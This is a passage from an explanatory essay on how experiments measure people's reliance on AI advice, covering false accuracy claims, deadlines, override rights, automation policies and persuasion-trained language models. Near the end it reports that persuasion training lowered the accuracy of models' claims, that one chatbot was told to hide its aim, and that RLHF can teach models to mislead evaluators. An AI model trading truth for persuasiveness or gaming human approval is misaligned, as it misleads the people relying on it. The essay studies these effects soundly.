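Jones and colleagues asked participants afterwards to rate how often the adviser had been wrong, from 1 to 7. In Experiment 1, the average rating was 3.0 for the adviser that was always right, 4.6 for the one that was right half the time and 5.6 for the one that was always wrong. The track record had changed *perceived capability*, or how good people believe the AI to be.

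Most of the cues in this section, such as high displayed confidence, an expert label or an assertive tone, probably work by giving people a reason to think that the AI is right. The experimenter has fixed the AI's actual capability but not what people believe about it, so a critic could say that the experiment still changes capability as people perceive it, which is the only form they can respond to.

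Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, analyse this problem in political surveys. They asked 3,080 Americans whether they would support attacking a country developing nuclear weapons, and randomly described the country as a democracy or not. People who read that it was a democracy also tended to assume it was richer and more likely to be Christian and an American ally. The groups differed on all ten background beliefs tested. Any difference in support for war could therefore come from those beliefs rather than from democracy itself.

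An experiment has *information equivalence* if the treatment does not change such background beliefs. Dafoe and colleagues show that this is closely related to the *exclusion restriction*, the assumption that a treatment affects the outcome only through the factor under study. In an experiment on AI advice, that factor is how strongly people follow the AI.

Whether a change in perceived capability matters depends on the question. A hospital may want to know whether diagnoses would improve if doctors followed its current software more. A message that raises doctors' opinion of the software is then just a way to increase compliance strength. But a researcher who wants to know whether an assertive tone is persuasive in itself has to rule out that people took the tone as a sign of accuracy.

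Even the hospital has a problem if perceived capability affects more than how often doctors follow the AI. Suppose that doctors are right 70% of the time alone, the AI is right 80% of the time, and doctors use its answer with probability 0.40. Team accuracy is 74%. A message praising the AI raises that probability to 0.60, which should increase team accuracy to 76%. If the message also makes doctors look at the images less carefully, so that their own accuracy falls to 65%, team accuracy stays at 0.60 × 80% + 0.40 × 65% = 74%. A researcher who measured only team accuracy and how often doctors followed the AI would wrongly conclude that following it more often has no benefit.

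### Three ways to deal with it

The simplest response is to measure the belief by asking each participant how many of the next 20 answers they expect the AI to get right, then comparing the groups. Dafoe and colleagues recommend such checks, called *placebo tests*, on beliefs that the treatment is not supposed to change. If an assertive tone makes participants follow the AI more often but doesn't raise the accuracy they expect, perceived capability becomes a less likely explanation. A small study could still miss a difference in beliefs.

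The timing of the question also matters, because asking before the advice may make people think harder about accuracy, while asking afterwards may record their reaction to the advice. The treatment can also change the belief, so adjusting for the belief in a regression would introduce the post-treatment bias described earlier.

Researchers can also tell every group how accurate the AI is. *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments* (Acharya, Blackwell and Sen, 2018) proposes designs that give some people information about a possible intermediate factor and withhold it from others. Suppose an assertive tone raises switching from 40% to 52% when people know nothing about the AI's accuracy, but only from 40% to 45% when everyone knows it is right 80% of the time. The 5-point rise is the effect of tone with stated accuracy held fixed. The comparison would suggest that most of the original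 12-point rise came from people treating the tone as a sign of accuracy.

Stating an AI's accuracy works only as well as people understand, believe and use the figure. *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy* (He, Buijsman and Gadiraju, 2023) found that familiar analogies could help people understand the figure, but that understanding it better did not necessarily lead them to rely on the AI better. People who accept that the AI is right 80% of the time may still hold different beliefs about individual cases, for example that an assertive answer is one of the right ones. In the survey about war, stating the country's alliances and trade reduced differences in beliefs about them but almost never eliminated those differences, and it did little to reduce differences in beliefs about other things, such as religion.

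A third option is to use a cue that participants know is uninformative. Dafoe and colleagues achieved the best balance of beliefs with a story in which whether a country was a democracy depended on whether its president happened to survive an assassination attempt. In an AI experiment, researchers could tell all participants that a computer picks plain or assertive wording at random and that the answer is the same either way. Participants would then have no good reason to treat the wording as evidence. In the used-car experiment, by contrast, participants did not know that agreement between the AI's assessments was uninformative.

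Telling people about the coin flip could also weaken the effect until the groups follow the AI equally often, leaving no difference to study. And people may still draw conclusions from the outcome of a random process. In another survey that Dafoe and colleagues describe, some people read that they had won a childcare place in their employer's lottery and others that they had lost. The two groups formed somewhat different beliefs about the employer, perhaps because winning suggested that it offered many places. Telling people about the coin flip isn't an option for stated accuracy and track record, because these affect following by giving people evidence about capability.

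### Telling people a false accuracy

The easiest way to change perceived capability is to lie about it. In *Deciding Fast and Slow*, Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020) told participants that an AI was 85% accurate when it was right on only about 60% of the cases that mattered. They were studying *anchoring bias*, the tendency to stay too close to a suggested answer, and say they stated a high accuracy to induce it.

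Participants used details such as study time and absences to predict whether students would pass a class. They first practised on 15 cases, learning the correct answer and the AI's prediction after each one. The researchers had picked these cases so that the AI's accuracy on them matched the 85% claim. The AI was 70.8% accurate on the full data the practice cases came from and 66.5% accurate on separate test data.

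In Experiment 1, the researchers also reversed eight of the AI's correct predictions on the 36 test cases, which reduced the number it got right from 29 (81%) to 21 (58.3%). The claim was badly wrong on those cases mainly because of these reversals. In Experiment 2, they instead withheld three useful pieces of information from the AI, which was right on 60% of the 40 test cases.

Rastogi and colleagues argue that such a gap is realistic, because an AI can do worse on new cases than on the data its developers used. That is a good reason to study misplaced trust, but it doesn't make the trust irrational. In *Experiment 2*, people working alone were right 61.9% of the time, and the groups with AI advice were right 61.0% to 61.9% of the time. When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice did worse than people who didn't, which the researchers took as evidence that anchoring is harmful.

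Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice “anchoring bias”?*, objects that participants had good reason to think the AI was 85% accurate, so it was reasonable to follow it. He also points out that people with advice did better when the AI was right, which roughly offset their losses when it was wrong.

A calculation supports this objection. Suppose that the person is right 62% of the time and that the person and the AI make errors independently. If the AI is right 85% of the time, it is right in this share of their disagreements:

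(0.85 × 0.38) / (0.85 × 0.38 + 0.15 × 0.62) = 78%

Someone who believes the claim should therefore side with the AI. With the true figure of 60%, the AI would be right in only 48% of disagreements, so it would hardly matter which answer the person chose. Following the AI therefore looks like a serious bias if we use the true accuracy, but sensible if we use the stated one. To test whether the false claim caused this behaviour, the researchers could have told another group the true figure. If that group followed the AI just as much, the claim would not be the cause.

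The false claim is less of a problem for comparisons between groups that all heard it, such as groups given different amounts of time to decide. But the results of those comparisons may apply only to people who greatly overestimate the AI.

Deception can also affect later research. Collins notes that economists avoid it partly because it erodes trust in experimenters. Participants who have learned that researchers sometimes invent accuracy figures may discount a true one. The experimenter then can't tell whether a weak response reflects doubt about the AI or about the study.

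The ethical harm of deceiving participants depends on the stakes and on what happens afterwards. A wrong prediction about an anonymous student harms nobody, but Rastogi and colleagues offered a bonus to encourage accuracy, and in such a study people who believe a false claim may lose money. Researchers could avoid this by paying everyone the full bonus at the end. Jones and colleagues also deceived their participants, since the adviser often argued for answers the researchers knew to be wrong. But they disclosed in the consent form that the study involved some deception, warned in the instructions that the adviser might be wrong, and afterwards gave participants an explanation and a list of the correct answers.

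Experimenters can often change perceived capability without saying anything false. They can disclose the AI's true accuracy to some people and not to others, as Bhattacharya and colleagues did. They could also show each participant a small random sample of the AI's real past answers. If the AI is right 80% of the time, about a third of samples of five would be all correct, and about a fifth would have only three correct answers. Participants would see different records by chance, and experimenters could truthfully tell them how the computer chose the samples.

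## Changing incentives, time or the right to override

Experimenters can also leave the AI, its presentation and its reputation alone, and change the situation of the person who decides. They can change what people earn, how long they have, what an override costs, or whether people may override at all. These changes range from a light push to full automation:

| Change | What the person can still do |
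|---|---|
| Pay more for right answers | Choose freely, with more reason to take care |
| Set a deadline | Choose freely, with less time to think |
| Tell people to follow the AI, without enforcing it | Disobey without a penalty |
| Charge for each override | Override when it seems worth the price |
| Cancel some overrides | Decide the remaining cases |
| Let the AI decide | Decide only the cases left over, if there are any |

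If the AI decides every case, compliance strength is 100% and team accuracy equals the AI's own accuracy.

### Pay and deadlines

In a two-choice task, a bonus for right answers gives people no direct reason to follow the AI more or less. When the person and the AI disagree, one of them is right, and the person earns most on average by choosing whichever answer seems more likely, whatever the size of the bonus. A larger bonus mainly gives people a reason to work harder to find the right answer, so it may change effort more than compliance strength.

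Haduong and Smith (2024), in *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making*, tested both pay and deadlines. They asked 302 online workers to judge whether 24 hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Participants answered, saw the AI's answer, and could then change their own. Each person did eight reviews under each of three conditions:

- a bonus of $0.50 for each right answer
- the same bonus, with a loss of $0.80 for each wrong answer
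- the $0.50 bonus only for right answers given within 30 seconds

The AI was right on half of the reviews in every condition. Some participants also saw an explanation, either highlighted words or a short text written by ChatGPT.

Haduong and Smith found that the threat of losing money made people spend 40% longer on their first answer, before they saw any advice, but only 10% longer considering the advice. They had expected the threat to improve how people used the advice, but it had no consistent benefit. People's attitude to risk also did not predict how they used the advice. That makes sense if only two outcomes are possible, because cautious people and risk-takers should both prefer the answer that is more likely to be right.

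Under the deadline, people took about 20 seconds per review instead of 30, and their final answers were less accurate. Haduong and Smith conclude that rushed participants relied more on the AI, and two participants reported doing so. But if people had simply followed the AI more, they would have switched more often to right advice as well as to wrong advice. Among participants who saw explanations, switching to right advice fell under the deadline while switching to wrong advice rose, which looks more like they became less selective. The evidence for either reading is weak, because time pressure did not significantly predict either kind of switching in the regressions, and each person had only about two chances per condition to make each kind of switch.

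Experts may respond to deadlines differently from online workers. *Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. They first worked alone and then, at least two weeks later, estimated the same images with an AI's prediction. In each round, they did half of the images under a 10-second countdown.

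| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Average error, working alone | 13.6 points | 15.3 points |
| Average error, with the AI | 11.7 points | 12.2 points |
| Reliance on the AI (0 to 1) | 0.48 | 0.54 |

The rise in reliance was statistically significant (p = 0.017), and Rosbach and colleagues interpret it as stronger anchoring on the AI's prediction. But the countdown also made the experts' unaided estimates worse while the AI's predictions stayed just as good, so a sensible person would give the AI more weight.

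The reliance score may also have risen because rushed estimates are less consistent. The score is the distance between the unaided and aided estimates, divided by the sum of that distance and the distance between the aided estimate and the AI's prediction. Suppose the AI predicts 60%, and a pathologist who ignores it happens to estimate 40% in the first round and 50% in the second. The score is 10 / (10 + 10) = 0.5, although the AI had no influence. If the countdown makes estimates more erratic, it can raise the score without making anyone rely more on the AI. Asking for a fresh estimate just before showing the prediction would have reduced this problem, but it would also have changed the task.

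### Instructions and charges

People may follow an instruction just because somebody gave it. In *AI Versus Humans as Authority Figures* (Suri, Gächter and Kube, 2026), 977 Americans saw 20 coins on a screen, each worth 10 cents. One coin disappeared every second, and participants could stop at any time and keep the rest. The rule was to wait for a signal, which came after 12 seconds, so obeying cost them at least $1.20. Nobody enforced the rule, and breaking it hurt no one. Yet 64.3% obeyed when they learned that ChatGPT had chosen the rule, and 63.9% when another online worker had.

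This task has no right answer, so it measures obedience to a rule rather than the use of advice. It still suggests that telling people to follow an AI could raise compliance strength without changing how accurate they think it is. The effect might be smaller for people with a professional reason to resist, such as a doctor who thinks the AI has missed a tumour.

A charge for overriding gives people a financial reason to follow. Suppose a right answer earns *B*, each override costs *F*, and the person thinks their own answer has probability *q* of being right. In a two-choice disagreement, overriding earns qB − F on average and following earns (1 − q)B. Someone who wants to earn as much as possible therefore overrides only if:

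q > 1/2 + F / (2B)

With a $0.50 bonus for a correct answer and no charge for overriding, the person overrides whenever they think their own answer is more likely to be right than the AI's. A $0.10 charge for overriding raises the confidence they need in their own answer from 50% to 60%. Extra paperwork or a required explanation could have a similar effect by making overriding take longer.

The charge for overriding discourages the overrides that people are least sure about. If their confidence is a good guide to who is right, these are also the least useful overrides, and people will follow the AI more selectively as well as more often. If people are confident in the wrong cases, the charge may remove their good overrides and leave their bad ones. Experimenters who use a charge therefore have to measure separately how often people follow right advice and how often they follow wrong advice,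 even though the AI's answers have not changed.

### Cancelling overrides in real businesses

Companies can randomly ignore some of their employees' overrides and compare the results. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power to Override* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at a car-parts retailer. A data-driven tool recommended removing products from particular stores, and the company's merchants could decide to keep them. The retailer randomised stores separately for each of 4,397 products, following the tool's recommendation in 15% of the stores and the merchants' decision in the other 85%.

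The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77% on average. They increased profits for products in the growth stage but reduced them for mature and declining products. Merchants may know things about a new product that its short sales history does not yet show. Because the experiment randomised stores rather than merchants, variation in merchants' ability could not explain the difference.

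A later experiment had the opposite result. In *Profit Implications of Judgmental Adjustments to Forecast Inputs* (Kesavan, Kushwaha and Steele, 2025), a spare-parts chain let merchants change the demand forecasts that its inventory algorithm used, which raised profitability by 4.92% compared with leaving the algorithm alone. Kesavan and colleagues divided the experiment's 17,476 products into ten equal groups by past gross margin. The top group accounted for about two-thirds of the net gain and the top two for 97%, while in some of the lower groups the merchants' changes reduced profits.

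Merchants in the 2020 study overrode the tool's final decision, whereas those in the later study changed a forecast and let the algorithm calculate how much stock to hold. People may do more good by correcting an algorithm's inputs than by overriding its decisions, but these experiments can't establish this because they also used different tools for different decisions.

*Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing* (Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments at Zalando, an online fashion retailer, that did more to separate good overrides from bad ones. An algorithm set each product's discount in each country. Managers could propose a larger discount, but had to use the same one in every country. During the experiments, managers proposed discounts as usual, but the company blocked their proposals for a random group of products.

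The first experiment lasted 15 days and covered about 33,000 products. To limit the risk, it included only the half of the managers' proposals that the company's software predicted would do worst. Blocking them raised prices by 30%, cut revenue by 60% and increased profit by 237%. The profit increase was so large partly because some of these products would otherwise have lost money.

The second experiment covered the whole range, about 650,000 products. Blocking every override raised prices by 14% on the products concerned and cut revenue by 38%, but had no significant effect on profit. Blocking the half of the overrides with the better forecasts reduced profit, while blocking the other half seemed to increase it, though not significantly.

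In the first experiment, managers did not know that the company was blocking any of their proposals, so they had no reason to put less thought into making them. The company also knew which of the algorithm's prices the managers would have rejected. Blocking therefore changed whether their overrides took effect, but not their effort or choices. Such secrecy would be hard to justify in a hospital, where a doctor needs to know which treatment a patient will get. It would also be hard to keep up for long, since managers would eventually notice their discounts were missing.

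People who are given the right to override may not use it. *Examining Behavioral Biases in Discretionary Pricing* describes a pharmacy chain that gave local managers authority to set prices. The managers began to use it only after two months. An experimenter who measured profits during the first month might have concluded that the managers' discretion was harmless, when they had not yet used it. Studies of override rights therefore need to report how often people override.

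### Judges who choose their own overrides

Researchers often have to study overrides that nobody randomised. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied judges who decide whether to release defendants on bail and can override an algorithm's recommendation. When they overrode the algorithm, 90% of the judges did worse than it, and most of these judges made overrides that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm in both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to use relevant private information more and to overreact less to highly salient events.

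This is a *quasi-experiment*, meaning the researchers looked for comparisons in existing data that resemble an experiment. It reveals less about cause and effect than Zalando's design because the judges chose which recommendations to override. A judge may override in unusually difficult cases, or because of something in court that the data do not record. Each judge's overrides are therefore not random, even if defendants reach judges more or less at random.

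Many of the outcomes are also missing. If a judge detains someone whom the algorithm would have released, nobody can observe whether that person would have missed a court date or committed a crime. Angelova and colleagues developed statistical tools for this problem, but any such method has to infer the missing outcomes from other defendants. At Zalando, by contrast, the randomly chosen products that kept their discounts showed what would have happened to the others if their discounts had not been blocked.

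The finding also doesn't mean that a court should take the right to override away from 90% of judges. The court would first need to identify the good judges from earlier cases and check that they stay good. Judges who lost the right might also read their cases less carefully. To measure the effects of removing the right, a court would have to assign it to judges at random.

### Automating, assisting and delegating with the same AI

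*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2025, revised August 2026) compared several ways of dividing decisions between people and one AI. Participants judged whether statements based on Wikipedia were true and could look them up online. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without internet access, gave a calibrated probability that each statement was true.

In the first stage, 1,501 Americans saw the AI's probability for every statement. Agarwal and colleagues measured how accurate people were at each level of AI confidence and used the results to design five policies. They then tested these on about 2,000 new participants, each of whom judged eight statements under every policy:

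| Policy | Right decisions |
|---|---|
| People decide everything without the AI | 68.9% |
| People decide everything and see the AI's probability | 72.3% |
| People decide everything and see one of three rough probabilities | 72.5% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest without its individual probabilities | 74.7% |
| AI decides when confident; people decide the rest and see its probabilities | 74.9% |

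The AI alone would have been right 73.3% of the time, slightly more often than people who decided every case with its help, but less often than when only some cases were automated.

In the first stage, people would have done better to accept the AI's answer when it gave a statement a probability below 33% or above 69%. When it gave a probability of 50%, its answer was no better than chance, while people were right 62% of the time. Raising compliance strength to 100% therefore helped in the confident cases and did harm in the uncertain ones. Showing people the AI's probabilities in the uncertain cases added almost nothing (74.9% against 74.7%).

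People could do worse than a confident AI because they gave its assessment too little weight or because they put less effort into their own research. Agarwal and colleagues, who call the first explanation *under-response*, separate the two in several steps.

A statistical model combined the AI's probabilities with the probabilities that people reported after seeing the AI's assessment. The best combination was right 75.3% of the time, while the people themselves were right 73.3%. Reduced effort can't explain this gap, because the model used only what people reported after whatever research they had done. At least 7.7% of people's mistakes therefore came from combining the information badly.

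Participants who saw the AI's probabilities put in less effort than those who did not. They spent less time on each statement (44.6 seconds against 48.3) and reported using outside sources less often (63% of the time against 69%). Effort fell most when the AI was confident.

Agarwal and colleagues estimated how much this drop in effort mattered by using the statements that people had judged without the AI. Those answers reflected only people's own information, so the researchers could estimate how good that information was for a given amount of time and searching. They then calculated how good it would have been with the lower effort that people made when they saw the AI's probabilities. The drop in effort reduced the accuracy of people's own information by only about 0.1 percentage points on average, but by 2.7 points when the AI was confident that a statement was false.

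Finally, they estimated that people gave the AI's assessment nearly the right weight but were far too sure of their own information. When participants said a statement was certainly false, it was true 29% of the time. Correcting this overconfidence would have raised accuracy by 1.7 points, while correcting the weight on the AI would have added 0.1. Praising the AI might therefore have made people follow it more, but would not have addressed the main cause of their under-response.

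These estimates assume that time, clicks on a search link and reported use of sources capture all the relevant effort. If people with the AI spent just as long on a statement but thought less carefully, the method would overestimate the quality of their information and wrongly attribute the resulting mistakes to overconfidence. Agarwal and colleagues did not preregister this part of the analysis. They also note that an earlier study found the reverse among professional radiologists, who gave the AI too little weight and showed no overconfidence.

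They then estimated what would happen with a better AI if people responded to each stated probability as before. GPT-5.6 Sol with web search was right on 86.4% of a sample of the statements. According to their model, people who saw its probabilities and made every decision themselves would be right 83.0% of the time. With GPT-4o on the same sample, the model gives 74.1% for people with the AI and 73.3% for the AI alone. Letting people override the AI would therefore change from a gain of 0.8 points to a loss of 3.4 points. The best policy would still assign 13.9% of the statements to people, but would improve on full automation by only 0.4 points. These estimates assume that people's responses stay fixed, but real users might respond differently once they learned how good the new AI was.

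### Why imposed following differs from chosen following

All the stronger designs take away some of the person's choice about when to follow, and people with the same compliance strength can get very different results depending on who chooses the cases. In the earlier example of 100 yes-or-no cases, the person and the AI disagreed on 30, and the AI was right on 20 of those. Compliance strength can reach 70%, or 21 of the 30, in several ways:

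| How the AI's answer prevails in 21 disagreements | When the AI is right | When the AI is wrong | Team accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A computer imposes it in 21 disagreements picked at random | 14 of 20 | 7 of 10 | 77% |
| The person accepts it in 12, and a computer cancels half of their 18 overrides | 15 of 20 | 6 of 10 | 79% |
| The person chooses all 21 | 17 of 20 | 4 of 10 | 83% |

The second row assumes the person freely accepts 10 right answers and 2 wrong ones, which gives a team accuracy of 78% before any cancellations. In the third row, the person is also good at choosing. A perfect chooser who followed the AI in 21 disagreements would reach 89%, and the worst possible chooser would reach 71%.

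Imposing the AI's answer at random matches the assumption in the simple formula for team accuracy that following is unrelated to whether the advice is right. The formula also gives 77% (0.70 × 80% + 0.30 × 70%). Random imposition is therefore a clean way to test the formula and a useful benchmark. In the table, team accuracy is 6 points higher when people can choose than under random imposition at the same compliance strength. But the 77% doesn't predict what would happen if training or persuasion led people to follow the AI in 70% of disagreements.

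Cancelling overrides instead measures how much the overrides people currently make help or hurt accuracy. In the second row, the person's 18 overrides are 10 mistakes and 8 good corrections, so cancelling half of them at random gains only 1 point. If this person became more willing to follow the AI, they would probably give up their least confident overrides first. The result could be better or worse than random cancellation, depending on how well their confidence matches their accuracy.

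### Detecting a change in effort

People have less reason to work on a case when they know the AI may decide it anyway. Deadlines leave them less time to work on it, while bonuses give them more reason to. Each of these can change the answer people give when they reject the AI's advice. Team accuracy could then change for reasons other than how strongly people follow the advice, which would violate the exclusion restriction.

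In the simple formula, a drop in people's own accuracy lowers team accuracy in proportion to how often they use their own answer. A 10-point drop lowers team accuracy by 6 points when people follow the AI with probability 0.40, by 3 points at 0.70, and not at all under full automation. Changes in effort are therefore a bigger problem for designs that leave most decisions to people.

To detect whether changing incentives, time or the right to override affects people's own judgment, researchers can record each person's answer before showing the advice and score those answers separately for each group. If the groups have similar people and cases, their first answers should be about equally accurate. Suppose that first answers are right 70% of the time without a deadline and 64% with one. The deadline has then made people's own answers less accurate, and it may also have changed how strongly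 they follow the advice. Researchers who recorded only final decisions might attribute the whole loss in accuracy to the AI's influence.

Experiments should measure the time people spend before the advice appears separately from the time they spend after it. In Haduong and Smith's experiment, the threat of losing money mostly lengthened the work on people's own answers, which a single total would have hidden. But time is not enough by itself. Agarwal and colleagues found that people spent about 8% less time when they saw the AI's probabilities, with hardly any loss in the quality of their own information. People may also spend longer on a case because they are confused or distracted.

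Asking people for a first answer before they see the AI's advice can change how much effort they make, because someone who would otherwise have glanced at the case and copied the AI now has to think about it. Researchers could ask for first answers on a random subset of cases and record final decisions and total time on every case. If people take much longer and follow the AI less often on the subset, they make less effort on the other cases than their first answers suggest.

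As another check, researchers can have a group work under the same deadline or bonus without any AI. Rosbach and colleagues included an unaided round, in which the countdown made the experts' own estimates worse. But researchers can't tell from such a group whether people work less because they expect an AI to help them or to overrule them. To find out, they need first answers from people who know that advice is coming and whether they will be free to reject it.

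## Training a language model to be more convincing

Researchers can keep the advice constant when an AI gives short answers that they can save and show again. But in a free conversation, a language model writes each reply in response to what the person has just said, and the same words both give the advice and make it persuasive. A model trained to be more convincing may pick different facts, leave out doubts or recommend something else, so if people follow it more often, they may not be following the same advice.

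Developers first train a *base model* to predict text, using a very large collection of documents. Further training, called *post-training*, turns it into an assistant with a particular way of answering. A separate *reward model* predicts how people will respond to a reply, and developers use its predictions to train the assistant or to choose among its replies.

### Larger models and persuasion training

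*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) compared the effects of model size and post-training on persuasion. In three experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models about a political issue, for nine minutes on average. The model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with that position from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation. The persuasive effect is the difference in final agreement between these participants and a control group that had no persuasive conversation.

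To study the effect of model size, the researchers took models whose weights anyone can download, ranging from half a billion to 405 billion parameters, and gave them the same post-training on 100,000 ordinary conversations. Persuasion rose by 1.83 points for each tenfold increase in the computing power used to train the base model. Across all the models, including commercial ones, the increase was 1.59 points. Among models that companies had post-trained in their own ways, persuasion had no reliable relationship with size.

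Models given identical post-training can still differ in capability. The larger models in this comparison also made more accurate claims, so capability and persuasiveness rose together, as they might when a factory manager buys a better decision aid.

The other comparison kept the model the same and changed its post-training. The researchers tried two methods, separately and together, on a small and a large version of Meta's Llama 3.1. The first method fine-tuned the model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from the first experiment. The second used a reward model trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a reply would shift someone's opinion. At each turn, Llama generated at least 12 possible replies, and the participant saw the one with the largest predicted shift.

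The reward model raised persuasion by 2.32 points, while fine-tuning had no detectable effect. With the reward model, the small Llama's persuasive effect rose from about 6 points to 9, making it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, a far larger model. The reward model added only 0.63 points on average to commercial models, perhaps because their possible replies were more alike, leaving it less to choose from.

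The largest difference was between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, although the researchers believed the two were the same size. They estimated that a hundredfold increase in computing power would add only 3.2 points. But the GPT-4o comparison is weaker evidence about post-training than the Llama one, because the researchers couldn't see what OpenAI had changed.

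### The loss of accuracy

Hackenburg and colleagues also used language models to check facts. One model picked out the checkable claims in each conversation, and another searched the web and scored each claim's accuracy from 0 to 100. They counted claims scoring above 50 as accurate. On a sample, the scores agreed well with those of professional fact-checkers (a correlation of 0.84).

| Change to the model | Persuasion | Share of claims that were accurate |
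|---|---|---|
| Llama with the reward model | +2.32 points | −2.22 points |
| Llama fine-tuned on persuasive conversations | +0.26 points (not significant) | +4.89 points |
| Newer GPT-4o instead of older | +3.50 points | −12.53 points |

Both changes that raised persuasion lowered accuracy. The reward model did this just by choosing among replies, without altering the weights of the model that wrote them, so an experimenter who checked only that both groups had the same weights would have missed the change. Fine-tuning came closer to changing one thing at a time, but it raised accuracy and left persuasion about the same, while a study of how strongly people follow advice needs to change persuasion and keep accuracy the same.

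Instructions had a similar effect. Telling a model to argue with facts and evidence made it 2.29 points more persuasive than telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. The newer GPT-4o's claims were 62% accurate under the facts-and-evidence instruction, compared with 78% under the other instructions.

Telling GPT-4o to use facts did not clearly make it a worse adviser. It made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation with that instruction and fewer than 10 without it. Roughly 16 were accurate and 10 inaccurate with the instruction, compared with at most 8 and 2 without it. A participant who could spot the false claims would have learned more from the version told to use facts, but one who believed everything would have accepted five times as many errors. Researchers who want to show that capability stayed the same therefore have to decide beforehand whether to measure it by the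 number of true claims, the share of claims that are true, or the correctness of the final recommendation.

The false claims do not seem to have caused the extra persuasion. In another condition, the researchers told the large Llama to make up information, and it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. Models that make many claims may get more of them wrong. The lower accuracy still spoils a comparison of decisions, because people who follow the more persuasive version are acting on less accurate advice.

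### Later and stronger models

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) repeated the basic method with newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They compared the models with 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, who chose the issues and spent about eight paid hours preparing. The models still shifted opinions by 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

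The AI's replies normally averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second. One condition made them as short and slow as a debater's, about 55 words after 92 seconds. This cut the AI's persuasive effect by 4.2 points, which left it level with debaters who had practised against the AI.

The models and the positions they argued for stayed the same, but the shorter replies cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The slower AI may have been less convincing because it gave people less information. If so, the treatment did not change persuasiveness with capability held fixed, because it changed the information people had as well as how they responded to it.

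Participants were also poor at telling accurate claims from inaccurate ones. Both kinds had about the same association with persuasion, and the share of a persuader's claims that were false was almost uncorrelated (0.05) with participants' sense that their partner had made things up. Experimenters therefore can't rely on participants to notice that a persuasive version has become less accurate and to discount its claims.

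The trade-off between persuasion and accuracy may be weaker in recent models. In *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra the same instruction to persuade with facts as in the 2025 experiments, and scored its claims by the same method. The model made nearly three times as many claims per message as the 2025 average, and 95.7% were accurate. They did not test the model without the instruction, but because accuracy can't exceed 100%, the instruction could have lowered it by at most 4.3 points. The result covers one model and 60 British policy issues, and the fact-checkers' web sources had changed since the 2025 experiments.

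Their experiment also shows how to change how persuasive a live conversation is without changing the model. All 1,500 participants talked with the same chatbot, and the computer running it received no information about which group they were in. In the control group, support for the policy rose by 12.6 points. A prominent label saying that the content was AI-generated made no meaningful difference. When a notice also revealed the chatbot's instructions, including the position it would argue for and the order to hide its aim, support rose by only 6.3 points.

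### Shifting opinions and following advice

A change of opinion doesn't measure compliance strength, because people can move along an agreement scale without changing sides, for example from 80 to 90 or from 20 to 30. Most political positions also have no right answer to score a decision against, so these experiments can't show whether a more persuasive model leads to better or worse decisions.

Techniques that change people's opinions can also work less well on their actions. In the 2026 study, Hackenburg and colleagues let people give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. A conversation with Claude raised donations by 21 pence over the control group, and one with a professional fundraiser raised them by 7 pence. For this task they gave Claude a different instruction, to explain what a donation achieves, because earlier research had found that packing a conversation with information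 worked less well for political action than for opinions. Five to ten months after the political conversations, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. Its effect on a new donation was undetectable after about four and a half months.

Experiments on questions with right answers come closer to advice-taking. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025), people earned money for correctly answering two-choice quiz questions while chatting with a persuader, either Claude 3.5 Sonnet or a person paid for successful persuasion. For each question, the persuader was randomly assigned to argue for the right or wrong answer.

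| | Claude | Human persuader |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right answer when the persuader argued for it | 88.6% | 85.1% |
| Chose the wrong answer when the persuader argued for it | 45.7% | 35.4% |

The experimenter decides which answer each persuader supports, so this design fixes the accuracy of the recommendations, although not the quality of the arguments. We can therefore calculate that if half of the recommendations are right, people choose the right answer 71.5% of the time with Claude and 74.9% with a human. Claude was more convincing but left people less accurate, because its advantage was larger for wrong answers. This may be partly because most people chose the right answers anyway, which left less room for Claude to do better when it argued for them.

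Liu and colleagues call these percentages compliance rates, but in the sense used here they are following rates, because they include people who would have chosen the same answer alone. Some participants took the quiz without a persuader, and their answers could be used as a baseline for estimating the persuaders' influence.

*AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making* (Greubel, Guhling and Herweg, 2026) used the same approach with investments. Participants chose between two virtual funds that tracked the same index. One fund ended up worth more whatever the market did, but its two kinds of fee made this hard to see. A chatbot based on GPT-5 mini raised the share of participants choosing the better fund by 23.6 percentage points when it promoted that fund, and lowered it by 29.3 points when it promoted the worse one. A chatbot that promoted each fund half the time would therefore lower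 the share by about 3 points overall, despite having a large influence on individual decisions.

### Approval without better answers

Most commercial assistants have had some *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a kind of post-training. People rate replies, a reward model learns to predict their ratings, and the developer trains the assistant to score well with the reward model. If the raters overlook mistakes, an answer can earn a high score by seeming right.

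*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) compared models before and after this training. The study used two 7-billion-parameter models, which are very small by the standards of late 2026. In a reading task, the model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. An evaluator then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In a programming task, evaluators had ten minutes to judge whether the model's program worked. Evaluators did not know which version of the model they were judging, and none saw the same question twice.

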